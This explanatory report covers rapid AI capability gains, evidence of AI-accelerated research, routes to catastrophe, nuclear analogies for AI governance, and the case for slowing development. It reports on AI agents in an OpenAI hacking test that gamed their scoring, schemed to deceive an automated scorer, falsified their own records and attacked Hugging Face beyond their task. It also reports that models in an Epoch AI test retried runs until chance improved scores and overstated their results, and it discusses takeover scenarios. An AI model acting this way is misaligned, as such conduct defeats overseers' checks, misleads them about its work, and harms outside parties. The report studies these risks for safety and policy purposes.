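# Preventing catastrophe from rapid AI capability gains: the strategies and the historical analogies behind them

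## What are rapid AI capability gains, and how could they end in catastrophe?

Rapid AI capability gains are large improvements in what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do that happen too quickly for laws, institutions and safety research to adjust. AI companies now use their own systems for much of the work of building the next ones, and the concern is that each better system could speed up work on its successor. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Takeoff is their term for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts years or decades. The end point is superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

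An AI model today is a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the model does well at the tasks its developers set. Training and running a model both require computing power, or compute, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. Because the weights are a file, anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, including someone who stole it. A company that has trained one capable model can also run thousands of copies of it at once.

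Developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line, and they cannot confidently infer it from the model's weights. Alignment is the problem of making a system pursue what its developers and users intend. Current methods partly work, but they fail often enough to worry the companies that use them, most of all with frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

### The feedback loop

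The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for rapid AI capability gains in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual activities could design a better machine than humans could. That machine could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that people often leave out when they repeat the argument.

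Good's reasoning establishes that a loop could exist. Whether the loop speeds up or dies out depends on how fast good ideas run out. A simple model makes this precise. Suppose a company's stock of chips stays fixed, and let software quality mean the amount of useful AI work those chips yield. Each doubling of the total research effort spent so far yields r doublings of software quality. One doubling of quality therefore requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each successive doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that twice as many copies working in parallel do it twice as fast. Each doubling of quality then also doubles the speed of research, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

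Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If r = 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so the next three take 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months. The first five doublings take about seventeen months in total. The next five take only about three more months, and the same chips then do about a thousand times as much work as at the start. If r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the one before. The second takes 8.1 months, the third takes 10.9, and the tenth is complete nearly 27 years after the start. AI does all the research in both cases. The dividing line is r = 1, where every doubling takes six months.

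Taken literally, the model with r = 2 gives infinitely many doublings in about twenty and a half months. This is impossible, because a fixed stock of hardware can do only so much however good the software is, and signals take time to cross a chip. A more important limit in the near term is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a standard economic formula in which labour and compute for experiments matter about equally. On that assumption, doubling the labour without adding chips speeds research up only by a factor of the square root of two, about 1.4. The multiplier in the model above then becomes 2^(1/r − 1/2), and the dividing line moves from r = 1 to r = 2. With r = 2, progress is now steady, with a doubling every six months, and with r = 0.7 each doubling takes almost twice as long as the last.

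But companies keep buying chips, and better software can reduce the compute that experiments need, so the true figure may lie between the two versions. Nobody has established the value of r. Ho and Whitfill, of the research group Epoch AI, argue that the whole debate over an intelligence explosion relies on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them.

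### The evidence in late 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company that makes the Claude models, said publicly that the loop had started. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build its successors, and proposed that companies limit the pace of capability gains. A chief executive could have several motives for such a statement, so outside evidence is valuable.

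The most direct outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and was given extensive access to Anthropic's internal data. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, reports its main finding that capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the preceding year, and that AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up that remains today. METR thought a range of 1.3 to 3 times was plausible. Others are seriously limited in how far they can check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

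Cotra argues that if overall progress is twice as fast, the researchers' work must have sped up by much more. Capabilities grow with both training compute and better algorithms, so if only algorithmic progress has sped up, it must be perhaps two to three times as fast. Labour is only one of two inputs to algorithmic progress, so Cotra squares that figure to get four to nine. Because easy discoveries also run out sooner at the new pace, Cotra settles on a speed-up of very roughly ten times, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

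Other measurements give smaller numbers, partly because they measure different things. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a training script with a randomly assigned Claude model. Those with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as users of the older Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold gain over the older model. Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so Kwa inferred that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. That inference assumes that today's code is as good and as concise as the older code, and some of Kwa's colleagues reject it.

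However, tests of whether AI can do research unaided suggest that it can't yet do so well. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI experiment from October 2026. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, each received 3,000 hours of AI chip time to invent a training technique. The experiment compared their results with those of a technique humans had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. That technique was published too late for either model to have seen it. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after the testers adjusted for its slower training, apparently by reusing known methods. Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both described their work as more novel and successful than it was. Newer models that already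 knew the human method also failed to match it. The two case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reach a similar conclusion, and the article warns that most benchmarks of AI research cover narrow tasks whose success is easy to check.

These results are compatible with METR's. A tool can multiply what skilled people get done long before it can replace them. Anthropic's researchers also choose the questions, discard bad results and work with internal models stronger than those Epoch AI tested. But the Epoch AI test is evidence against the claim that full automation has already arrived.

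*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how soon highly capable AI might arrive. In November 2026, all of the forecasters expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than replace the AI with a team of the world's best. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Months earlier, the most bullish of them had given the first milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

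The METR assessment changed the forecasters' estimates the most. From it they derived an acceleration of 1.7 times due to AI. Even their most aggressive earlier model had given less than a 4% chance of that pace for that month. Simple extrapolations of several trends then gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the trends come from the same company and some rely on its employees' reports about themselves. The forecasters also could not establish why their earlier model had been wrong. A government should therefore plan for a date in 2027 as a serious possibility, but the evidence is too weak to justify planning only for that date.

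In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July 2026 models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Amodei's second reason for alarm was an incident in July 2026 that did not involve superintelligence. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents (models that act on a computer by themselves) with a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a given weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had succeeded. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. Some agents were given tasks that were impossible because of an oversight by the test's designers.

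Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed. Agents looking for a way to cheat noticed traces of one another in a shared software store and turned it into a message board. Within days, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them, so they set out to deceive it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others persuaded agents with little budget left to run experiments that would benefit the rest but probably ruin their own chances.

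The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this project. The agents hoped to find records there that would reveal how the scorer worked. About 700 took part, and over 90% of those already established on the board joined quickly, although they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Agents also learned to falsify parts of their own records, and did so in small trials in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined. OpenAI had never switched on the scorer's check that the agents were trying to defeat.

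Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they call often unreliable. They could not run the internal model most involved. The agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Even so, the central facts rest on the agents' own messages and are hard to explain away. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the episode a major warning shot and possibly the last. Nobody had instructed the agents to cooperate, and they were only trying to get a passing score.

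### Four routes to catastrophe

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) groups the ways advanced AI could end in disaster into four categories: loss of control, misuse, war between great powers, and the lasting seizure of power. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. Their categories are useful even to readers who think their probabilities are too high, because rapid capability gains make each kind of disaster worse in a different way.

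Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and humans can no longer stop them. Barnett and Scher regard this as the default outcome of building superintelligence soon, and expect it to end in human extinction. The July incident shows the mechanism at low stakes. Amodei worries that a similar swarm with greater abilities might be able to take over much of the internet six to twelve months from September 2026. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, goes further and sees a potential takeover by AI within six to twelve months, as Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

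Speed matters because developers find and fix faults by testing a model, studying what went wrong and changing how they train the next one. If capabilities double several times during one such cycle, the lessons will be about an obsolete system. Companies might respond by having AI do the safety research too. They have a reason to hesitate, because both models in the Epoch AI test misreported their results on a question that humans could check, and much of alignment research is harder to check.

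Even if an AI works as intended, a terrorist group or a reckless individual could misuse it to attack computer networks or develop a biological weapon. Societies have coped with dangerous knowledge in the past partly because it spread slowly and defenders had years to catch up. Rapid capability gains give defenders less time, and AI does not speed up attackers and defenders equally. For example, AI may help defenders design a vaccine in days, but testing, manufacturing and distributing it would still take months.

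Rapid capability gains could lead to war before anyone has built a superintelligence. A state that sees a rival pulling ahead has to consider how much the lead will matter later, and in a self-reinforcing process a constant lead in time becomes a growing lead in ability. In the model with r = 2, a country six months ahead has software twice as good as its rival's at month six and nearly twelve times as good at month eighteen, though it is still only six months ahead. The rival therefore has a motive to strike or sabotage early, and the leader has a motive to hurry and to hide its progress. With r = 0.7, the relative advantage from a six-month lead shrinks over time.

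In the fourth route, which Barnett and Scher call authoritarianism or lock-in, a regime or set of values becomes impossible to dislodge. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to obey. AI able to do those jobs would remove that check, and a fast takeoff could give one company or government control of it before legislatures or courts understood what it could do. Reducing the other risks can increase this one, because keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, or stopping a race, usually means giving a few people more control over AI.

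### Four scenarios

Barnett and Scher also sketch four ways in which governments might respond, and rate each against the four dangers.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | States build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, then probably use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The US government races to superintelligence and seeks control over AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
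| Light-Touch | Companies go on developing AI with little state interference | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | States keep AI progress slow by threatening to wreck one another's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The off switch and the halt are separate steps. An off switch is the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping, such as a register of where the advanced chips are and an agreement on who may inspect them. A halt is the decision to use that machinery, and Barnett and Scher think a halt might have to last decades. They recommend building the off switch now because governments could agree to that even if they disagree about whether they will ever need it. They concede that the scenario is hard to bring about and is "not a complete strategy", since a halt must end somehow.

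The ratings are the two researchers' own judgements, and they depend heavily on the belief that nobody will learn to align superintelligence in the time a race allows. Someone who thinks alignment is difficult but manageable would lower the first figure for the National Project and might then prefer it to a world of competing companies, since it scores better on misuse. In MIRI's view, winning the race gains the winner nothing. MIRI's *Summary* of the work argues that even if the United States beat every rival, it would sooner or later lose power to the systems it had built.

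MIRI considers permanent authoritarian rule a fairly small risk if many states build the off switch together, but a much larger one if a halt comes only after a single country has gained a decisive lead. The four boxes don't cover every option. A coordinated slowdown like the one Amodei proposed falls between the off switch and Light-Touch, which described the world of April 2026 well enough. Companies would keep training new models while outsiders checked how fast they were going.

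## What can a comparison with nuclear weapons prove about AI?

Plans to slow AI, halt it or win the race for it usually cite a precedent, and it is usually a nuclear one. António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) recounted that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI, modelled on the body that regulates American nuclear power plants. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", after the programme that built the first atomic bombs. The three men drew on different parts of nuclear history, so Guterres's comparison leads to international inspectors, Altman's to a national regulator and Wright's to a crash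 programme.

### How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy uses a better understood case (the source) to draw a conclusion about a poorly understood one (the target). In the standard form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the premises are that the source and target are alike in certain known respects and that the source has some further feature. The conclusion is that the target has that feature too. This conclusion can be false even if both premises are true.

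In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun as Earth does, turn on their axes and, in several cases, have moons. Reid thought it not unreasonable that they might be inhabited too. The similarities were real, but Reid did not know which of them, if any, made Earth habitable. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann had better grounds for a similar inference. One of the compounds Schaumann was testing against spasms resembled morphine chemically, and it made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that it would also relieve pain, and it did. A drug's structure largely determines what it does in the body, so there was reason to expect the two drugs to share other effects. Schaumann could also test the guess on animals first, but there is no comparable way to test a treaty.

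The philosopher Mary Hesse turned this difference into a condition. The features that two cases share must help to cause, in the first case, whatever the argument infers about the second, and nothing known about the second case may rule out the same cause there. The condition is too strict for mathematics, which has no causes, but it suits policy, where nearly every claim is that a measure will cause a result. It also rules out many popular parallels. The Manhattan Project cost under $50 billion and investment in AI data centres exceeds $400 billion, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Both sums are enormous, but the Manhattan Project's budget is not what later persuaded countries to accept inspectors, so this similarity is no evidence that they would accept them for AI.

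### Four uses of a precedent

How similar AI and nuclear weapons must be depends on what the comparison is meant to prove. One precedent is enough to prove that something can happen. Between 1944 and 1951, for example, great powers discussed giving up a decisive weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe describe those years in one of the works that Hatz (2025) reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. American officials proposed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body, and the Soviet Union refused. The episode proves that such talks are possible, but not that they can succeed.

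Estimating how often something works requires many cases, chosen without regard to their outcomes. Suppose someone has no idea how often treaties on dangerous technologies succeed, and treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If they then learn of one success in one attempt, the probability that the true rate is below x becomes x². This gives a 95% probability that the rate is between 16% and 99%, a range too wide to be a useful estimate. There was more than one nuclear agreement, but many of them involved the same two superpowers in the same rivalry, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases would.

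Copying an institution is the most demanding use of a comparison, because the designer has to know what made the original work and find each of those causes, or a substitute, in the new setting. If one essential cause is missing, the copy may fail even if it otherwise closely resembles the original.

A warning requires much less similarity between the two cases, because only the cause of the old failure has to be present again. Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project despite its security, and AI models, though they have little in common with bombs, are also worth stealing. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studied the episode, infers that an AI project cannot put off its safety work until just before the end and count on a secret lead to give it enough time, since rivals would stay close behind.

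Hatz's review is a good guide to how researchers use the comparison. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that draw on nuclear history or strategy to make recommendations about AI, followed up their references, and ended with 43 works. They deal with the early years of a transformative technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, or safety regulation within one country. Hatz mainly finds that much of this work does not depend on AI closely resembling the bomb. Researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn what to avoid, and cite the bold proposals of the 1940s to make equally bold ones respectable today. Hatz argues that critics who merely list differences miss this, because it is useful to discover that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

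That is right about warnings and proofs of possibility, but it does not help anyone who wants to copy an institution. Hatz's selection of works also favours the comparison. The search excluded works that discuss the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, and works that recommend nothing, which probably removed some of the outright sceptics. Borrowing concepts is also risky, because people who adopt a term tend to adopt its conclusions too. For example, most of the scholars Hatz reviews reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is not a specific weapon, yet the phrase remains common in public debate.

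### Shulman's three differences

*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) was one of the earliest careful comparisons, written when AI could do very little. Some people who expected an intelligence explosion were arguing that competition between countries would defeat attempts to slow it by regulation, and they cited failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Carl Shulman asked how far the nuclear record applies to AI. Two years later, Shulman and Armstrong set out three differences between the two cases in an extended abstract.

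A small lead in AI research could become a large military gap. In most military technology, a country that is slightly behind can still deter an attack with older weapons. In an intelligence explosion, a rival a few months behind might be many generations of technology behind. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. A four-year delay like the Soviet Union's could be longer than the whole intelligence explosion. The value of a lead depends on r in the doubling model and on how quickly rivals can copy or steal the leader's work. Espionage contributed much to the Soviet bomb of 1949.

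Shulman and Armstrong next argue that developing AI could itself cause the disaster, whereas a bomb is dangerous mainly when someone uses it. Scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Informal calculations made this look extremely improbable, and the formal analysis came only after the tests. Leaders therefore never had to decide whether to give up a decisive weapon to avoid a serious risk of destroying the world, so the nuclear record offers little evidence of what they would do.

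Competitors developing AI might face a conflict between their own interests and the common interest. The winner of a race would collect most of the benefit while everyone bore the risk, so each competitor has a reason to accept more danger than all of them together would want. Extra computing power makes the conflict worse because it lets AI systems work faster, or in more copies, than people can supervise. The attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of a test, is a small example of the kind of accident Shulman and Armstrong had in mind.

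The remaining difference between nuclear weapons and AI is verification. Bomb-makers need rare materials and large specialised equipment, but Shulman and Armstrong thought that AI research needed only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor both throughout a country. Punishment would also be harder. Other states can impose sanctions on a country they catch building bombs, but a country that had secretly completed an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore them. Part of this argument is out of date, because frontier AI now depends on very expensive data centres, which are harder to hide than a team of researchers. Even so, chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and controls on hardware become much less effective once trained weights leak.

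Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to coordinate. Past failures of nuclear arms control are therefore weaker evidence against AI agreements than they seem. States might accept intrusions for AI safety that they refused for nuclear arms control if they came to believe AI was more dangerous.

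### The case for the comparison and the case against it

The usual argument for comparing AI with nuclear weapons rests on three similarities, none of which depends on an intelligence explosion. Nuclear physics led to both power stations and bombs, and an AI model that helps to design a vaccine might also help to design a pathogen. A nuclear war would harm countries that had no part in it, and so would an AI system that escaped human control. The United States and China now compete over AI much as the United States and the Soviet Union competed over nuclear arms.

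These similarities are real, and they explain why nuclear weapons were a problem that states could neither ignore nor solve alone. They don't explain why attempts to control the weapons partly worked. AI closely resembles nuclear weapons in what makes them dangerous, but much less in what helped those attempts succeed, so the nuclear case is more useful as a warning about AI than as a model for controlling it.

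Critics focus on those causes of success. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), from AI Frontiers, lists three obstacles. First, AI is useful in almost every industry, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so broad limits on AI would cost far more. Second, a bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which a group of suppliers can withhold, but no input to AI is as scarce. Third, even a crude, old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas an AI system's value rises gradually with its performance. Commerce adds to the difficulty because private companies build frontier AI and make money by getting as many people as possible to use it, whereas the US government led nuclear weapons research from the start.

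These objections are strongest for the AI that businesses use every day and weaker for superintelligence. The article concedes that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, as the bomb seemed to do in 1945, but calls that prospect ambiguous and unproven. Even so, a government that thinks superintelligence may be a year or two away will act on the possibility, and its rivals will respond. Private ownership could also change, because a government can take control of an industry, though it cannot make AI less useful.

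The whole world learned that atomic weapons existed from the bombing of Hiroshima and the American announcement that followed. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar, argues in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists that AI may never have such a moment, which could delay any response. Recognition was slow even in the nuclear case. When American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet test in 1949, analysts disagreed about what they meant, and President Truman apparently went on doubting that the Soviet Union had the bomb. A government could similarly miss a rival's breakthrough in AI, or see the evidence and refuse to believe it.

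Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, accepts part of the comparison. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few AI companies can decide to release models that might eventually harm millions of people. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, and Gibbons sees similar concern about the power of AI executives. The comparison works as a warning against leaving such decisions to one person, because the danger has the same cause in both cases.

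But Gibbons also points out that a launch order kills directly, within about half an hour, while a released model causes harm later, when people misuse it. Gibbons adds that nothing in nuclear history corresponds to publishing a powerful capability for anyone to use and improve. A rule that a second person must approve every launch is therefore easy to write, whereas for AI someone would first have to establish which releases are dangerous. Gibbons wants to give the US government time to deal with such threats.

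LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast episode from October, reach the related conclusion that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent task, and should come before international frameworks. Nuclear governance developed in that order. Congress put American nuclear work under a civilian commission in 1946, and the IAEA opened in 1957. But if a superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027, as the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect, governments may not have eleven years to move from domestic to international governance.

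### Do such comparisons change policy?

Gibbons believes that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The nuclear analogy became dominant fairly recently. In 2023 Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, and nuclear weapons were just one of them, listed as an example of a "critical strategic asset". Maas noted that comparing AI to nuclear weapons draws policymakers' attention to state rivalry and proliferation, while comparing it to electricity draws their attention to industry, jobs and inequality. By September 2026 Gibbons judged that the nuclear analogy had prevailed over the rest.

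Some evidence suggests that the choice of analogy matters. For over a decade the American military treated the internet as "cyberspace", one more domain of conflict like land or sea, and Maas says this framing helped expand the military's role and create US Cyber Command. Maas also cites a 2011 experiment on crime. Participants who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards law-and-order measures, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health, though most of them still preferred law and order.

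There is less evidence about the nuclear comparison itself. *From tools to thieves* (2025) describes a large survey of the metaphors Americans use for AI, but the survey records how people already see AI, so it can't show whether hearing AI compared to a bomb changes what they support. Gibbons's best example is a 2024 recommendation to Congress by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. That shows an official body using the analogy, but the commission may have wanted such a programme anyway and chosen the name to persuade. Even so, *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's international security research centre CISAC, gives a good reason to be cautious about the comparison: equating AI with nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

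### A test for any analogy

Five questions are enough to test most of the historical comparisons in this debate.

1. What exactly is the source case, and is the account of it accurate?
2. Is the comparison meant to show that something is possible, to estimate how often it succeeds, to supply a template or to give a warning?
3. What caused the success or failure in the source case?
4. Is each of those causes present for AI, or is there a substitute?
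5. Does another precedent fit equally well and lead to a different conclusion?

The claim that "AI needs its own IAEA" uses the International Atomic Energy Agency as a template for an AI agency. The IAEA keeps account of nuclear material, chiefly in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and it has had trouble with enforcement, as Hatz notes. The table shows what the IAEA's work depends on, drawing on Panda's essay and on the objections from AI Frontiers.

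| What the IAEA relies on | What AI offers |
|---|---|
| A material that no bomb can do without | Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers move them and better software reduces the number needed |
| An amount that counts as dangerous, set mostly by physics | No fixed amount of compute, because data and training methods also matter |
| State control of the material in weapons programmes | Private companies that make, sell and own most of the chips |
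| A bargain: countries that give up weapons get peaceful nuclear technology | Access to AI's benefits might serve, but the terms would be hard to settle |
| Broad agreement about the danger after Hiroshima | Continuing disagreement about the risks |

Chips and shared benefits are possible substitutes for two of the five, and the other three currently have none. The table also leaves out a difference in which countries would be inspected. The IAEA mainly checks countries that do not have nuclear weapons, while an agency meant to prevent a dangerous AI race would have to check the countries in the lead, above all the United States and China.

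AI Frontiers prefers bodies that set standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. That precedent suits everyday commercial AI quite well but suits a race to superintelligence badly. Every country wants its own airliners to land safely and gains little by secretly ignoring aviation rules, whereas a country racing to superintelligence could gain a lot by secretly ignoring the rules on AI.

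So the IAEA, at least in its present form, does not work as a template for AI. It does show that sovereign states can accept foreign inspection of an industry they consider vital, because many countries have done so. That is reason enough to work out what inspectors of AI chips would look for. But the IAEA's record in countries without nuclear weapons cannot settle whether the United States and China would admit them.

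## What would slowing AI development gain?

Inspectors of AI chips would have nothing to enforce unless governments first agreed to restrain AI development, and restraint has its own downsides. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, has weighed those downsides at length. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) names three "security factors" in the development of advanced AI. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be. Capability restraint is the ability to hold development back, or steer it, when safety requires it.

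Carlsmith argues for restraint because making each generation of AI safe takes time, and developers who build the next generation before finishing that work may lose control of it. AI can do much of the safety research, which shortens the time needed but does not eliminate it. Someone who accepts that developers could lose control this way, yet rejects restraint in all circumstances, has no plan for surviving it. The argument supports having the means to slow down, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes", more strongly than it supports slowing down on any particular date.

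Competing countries can still have reason to hold back. In Carlsmith's example, a country puts the chance of human extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the country does better to rush too. If the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%. Suppose the country values extinction at 0 and a world under its own leadership at 1. Rushing alone is then worth 0.5, while mutual restraint is worth 0.9 times the value of a world with shared leadership. Restraint is better if the country values that shared world at more than about 0.56. A mutual slowdown could therefore hold once both countries had begun it, though a government that thinks the danger is imaginary would rush regardless.

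Carlsmith's doubts concern how real governments would practise restraint. States can find data centres, but they can hardly tell whether a rival is secretly improving its algorithms, and the surveillance needed to be sure would itself be frightening. Before approving the next step in AI, examiners would need to see a project's secrets, which neither the United States nor China wants the other to have. Enforcement might also give one government or project too much power, or let authoritarian states catch up. Carlsmith still favours serious work on restraint, and thinks a pause of at least a few years is feasible if a large coalition of countries wants one.

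### What the time is for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, used an open letter to ask all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It wanted developers and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, but no leading company stopped.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two to work on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, and Amodei compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, which Amodei calls an "almost endless gold mine of insight",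 do misbehave in ways worth studying.

*AI pause will likely backfire* argues against any pause by pointing to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study and mostly did theory, philosophical argument and the occasional toy experiment. This history gives the argument some support, but a slowdown now would leave researchers with the models they already have, so they would be far better placed than they were in 2019. The essay also argues that alignment and capability research are almost inseparable, so that stopping one stops the other. This point is harder to answer. A proposal from the AI Futures Project to cap the compute that companies spend on capabilities runs into this difficulty, because the cap covers any work that makes models more capable, even if the work also makes them safer.

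With more time, researchers could try to find out how training produced the agents' behaviour in the July incident at OpenAI, which Wijk and colleagues did not investigate. This would mean retraining models under varied conditions and comparing the results. Because such agents can falsify their own records, researchers also need ways to detect deception that do not rely on what a model writes. One approach is to identify which patterns of activity inside a model produce a given behaviour.

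Outside testers also need time. annawang (2026) points out in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that more capable models can have faults that short tests miss, such as those that appear only when many agents work together or one agent works for a long time. Companies could also use a slowdown to protect their model weights. Parrack (2026) notes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the leading companies are not on course to be able to stop a foreign state from stealing them.

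People outside the AI companies could also use the extra time. Amodei wants the public to have a say in how society uses AI, and Sam Altman has spoken of giving society time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). These benefits would not come automatically. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies must use the time to put serious preventative controls in place, which still seemed to be missing.

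How much time alignment research needs depends partly on who does it. Human alignment researchers are few and slow, so Carlsmith puts most hope in AI systems that do the research. This requires chips and fairly capable models, so a ban that shut down every large data centre would also stop the AI-run alignment research it was intended to allow time for.

### The case for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think that slowing AI development would only delay disaster, and that the only safe course is a worldwide halt until alignment is solved. They argue that lessons from today's models may not carry over to a superintelligence, and that a fatal mistake with the first one would leave nobody to correct it. Because they think even the best human scientists are not intelligent enough to solve alignment, they want people to use the halt to find ways to enhance human intelligence,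 then leave the problem to the enhanced researchers.

The AI Futures Project recommends a similar policy but is less pessimistic about human researchers. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race regardless, Lifland would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. In July 2026, the group had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, its benefits are great, and Amodei believes companies can build it safely.

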